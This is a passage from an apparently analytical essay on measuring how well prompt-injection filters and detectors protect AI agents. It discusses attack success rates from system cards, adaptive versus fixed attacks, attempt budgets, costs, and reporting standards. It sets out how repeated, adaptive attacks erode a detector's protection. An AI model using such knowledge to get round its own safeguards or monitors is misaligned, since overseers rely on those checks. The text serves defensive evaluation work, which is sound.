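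The 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain larger contrasts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The newer test is probably harder than the one used for Opus 4.5, since 31.5% was an improvement on Sonnet 4.6's 50.7% in the same table, so the results don't show that Opus 4.8 is four times as easy to attack as Opus 4.5. OpenAI's single score for GPT-5.5 isn't comparable with these figures, because it measures robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

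If no attack in a test succeeds against the model alone, the test can compare the guards added to it only by how many harmless tasks they block. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so no filter could have improved the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Even if the scenarios were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

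### Equal effort against every arm

Fixed attacks understate the risk. In BrowseSafe++, the original injections succeeded at most 4.00% of the time against any agent, while the revised attacks succeeded between 30.66% and 95.41% of the time. Fixed attacks can also succeed too rarely to measure a filter's effect. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on only 5 of 1,024 tasks. Even a filter that stopped all five would not show a statistically significant effect, because five differences would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

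How much a guard helps depends heavily on how long the attacker keeps trying. The table shows how many of the 1,024 tasks Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded on against the Gemini agent (counts calculated from the published rates).

| Attempts allowed per task | Agent alone | Agent with detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 14 | 66% |
| 8 | 808 | 618 | 24% |
| 64 | 958 | 862 | 10% |

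Vendors could correctly claim either that this detector stops two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed or that it stops one tenth. If an evaluator allowed 8 attempts against the agent alone and 64 against the agent with the detector, the detector would appear to make things worse, with 84% of tasks lost with it and 79% without it.

Equal effort also means that the attacker has the same model, budget and feedback in every arm and is allowed to adapt to whichever guard is in place. Replaying attacks developed against the unguarded model will make the guard look better than it is. If the attacker adapts to the filter but not to the judge, the comparison favors the judge. A guard can also help by slowing an attack that eventually succeeds. In this experiment, the detector raised the average number of attempts per task from 9.7 to 17.0 (counting a failed search as 64), and an operator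 who acts on repeated flags could use the extra time to block the attacker.

### Cost, age and access

Full tests with fixed attacks have a modest cost. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4o through AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases cost about $35 in 2024, and the 97 harmless tasks about $4. One pass through four arms would therefore cost roughly $156, plus the cost of the guards. Tests with revised attacks are much more expensive, because the two arms in the table above took about 27,000 agent runs (the average number of attempts times 1,024 tasks, summed over both arms), and other models had to write and criticize the attacks.

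An evaluator can avoid most of the agent runs by recording the unguarded agent once. The evaluator can then run each filter on the recorded tool outputs and count how many of the successful attacks it would have flagged in time. Debenedetti and colleagues released their agents' full outputs and conversations, so anyone with a new filter can do this. Replaying recordings can't show how an agent behaves after a block or how an attacker responds to one, but it is a good way to narrow a dozen filters down to two or three for a live test.

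Results also go out of date quickly. Among the distinct injections that Chen and colleagues collected, role manipulation grew from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. An unchanged filter that is weak on role manipulation would have caught a smaller share of injections over those months. The protected models change too, which alters the set of attacks that a guard needs to catch. This is a reason to publish the test code and the date of every run, so that others can repeat the experiment with new attacks and models. Classification scores go out of date for the same reasons, so there is little reason to return to them.

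Access to the model is the hardest of these problems. Some detectors need access to the protected model's internal activity. PVDetector, by Wang and colleagues, compares that activity with patterns the model shows when a request falls outside the application's purpose, so outsiders can't use it with a hosted model that returns only text. And if a provider always runs its own filters, outsiders can't test the model alone. They can only measure what another guard adds to the model and those filters together, which may be little, just as Prompt Guard 2 added little once AlignmentCheck was in place.

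That is still the right experiment for a customer, who buys the two together. But only the provider can run the missing arm of the experiment, which is needed to answer the wider question of what specialized filters contribute. Anthropic's figures show that a provider can do this, but the public would learn more if providers also reported results for each safeguard separately, including the harmless tasks it prevents.

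### What to report

The evaluator should set the success conditions before the first run and report them with the results. Chen and colleagues' instructions for judging whether an agent followed an injection contain an amendment that widens the definition of following one. Such a change is harmless before anyone has seen the results, but afterward it can determine the ranking.

| | Which component classifies better | How much a guard adds |
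|---|---|---|
| Definition | The wording used for labels and judge prompts | What counts as a successful attack and a completed task |
| Inputs | Sources, dates and known overlap with training data | Tasks, each with and without an attack |
| Settings | Thresholds, all judge prompts, and false-positive rates on separate traffic and on the test | The guard's position and what happens after a flag |
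| Attacker | Whether the attacks are fixed or revised, and against which system | Attempts, budget and feedback, equal in every arm |
| Results | Detection and false-positive rates, with the disagreements in each direction | Successful attacks and completed harmless tasks in every arm |
| Uncertainty | Paired tests and intervals clustered by source | Paired tests by task, with repeated runs |
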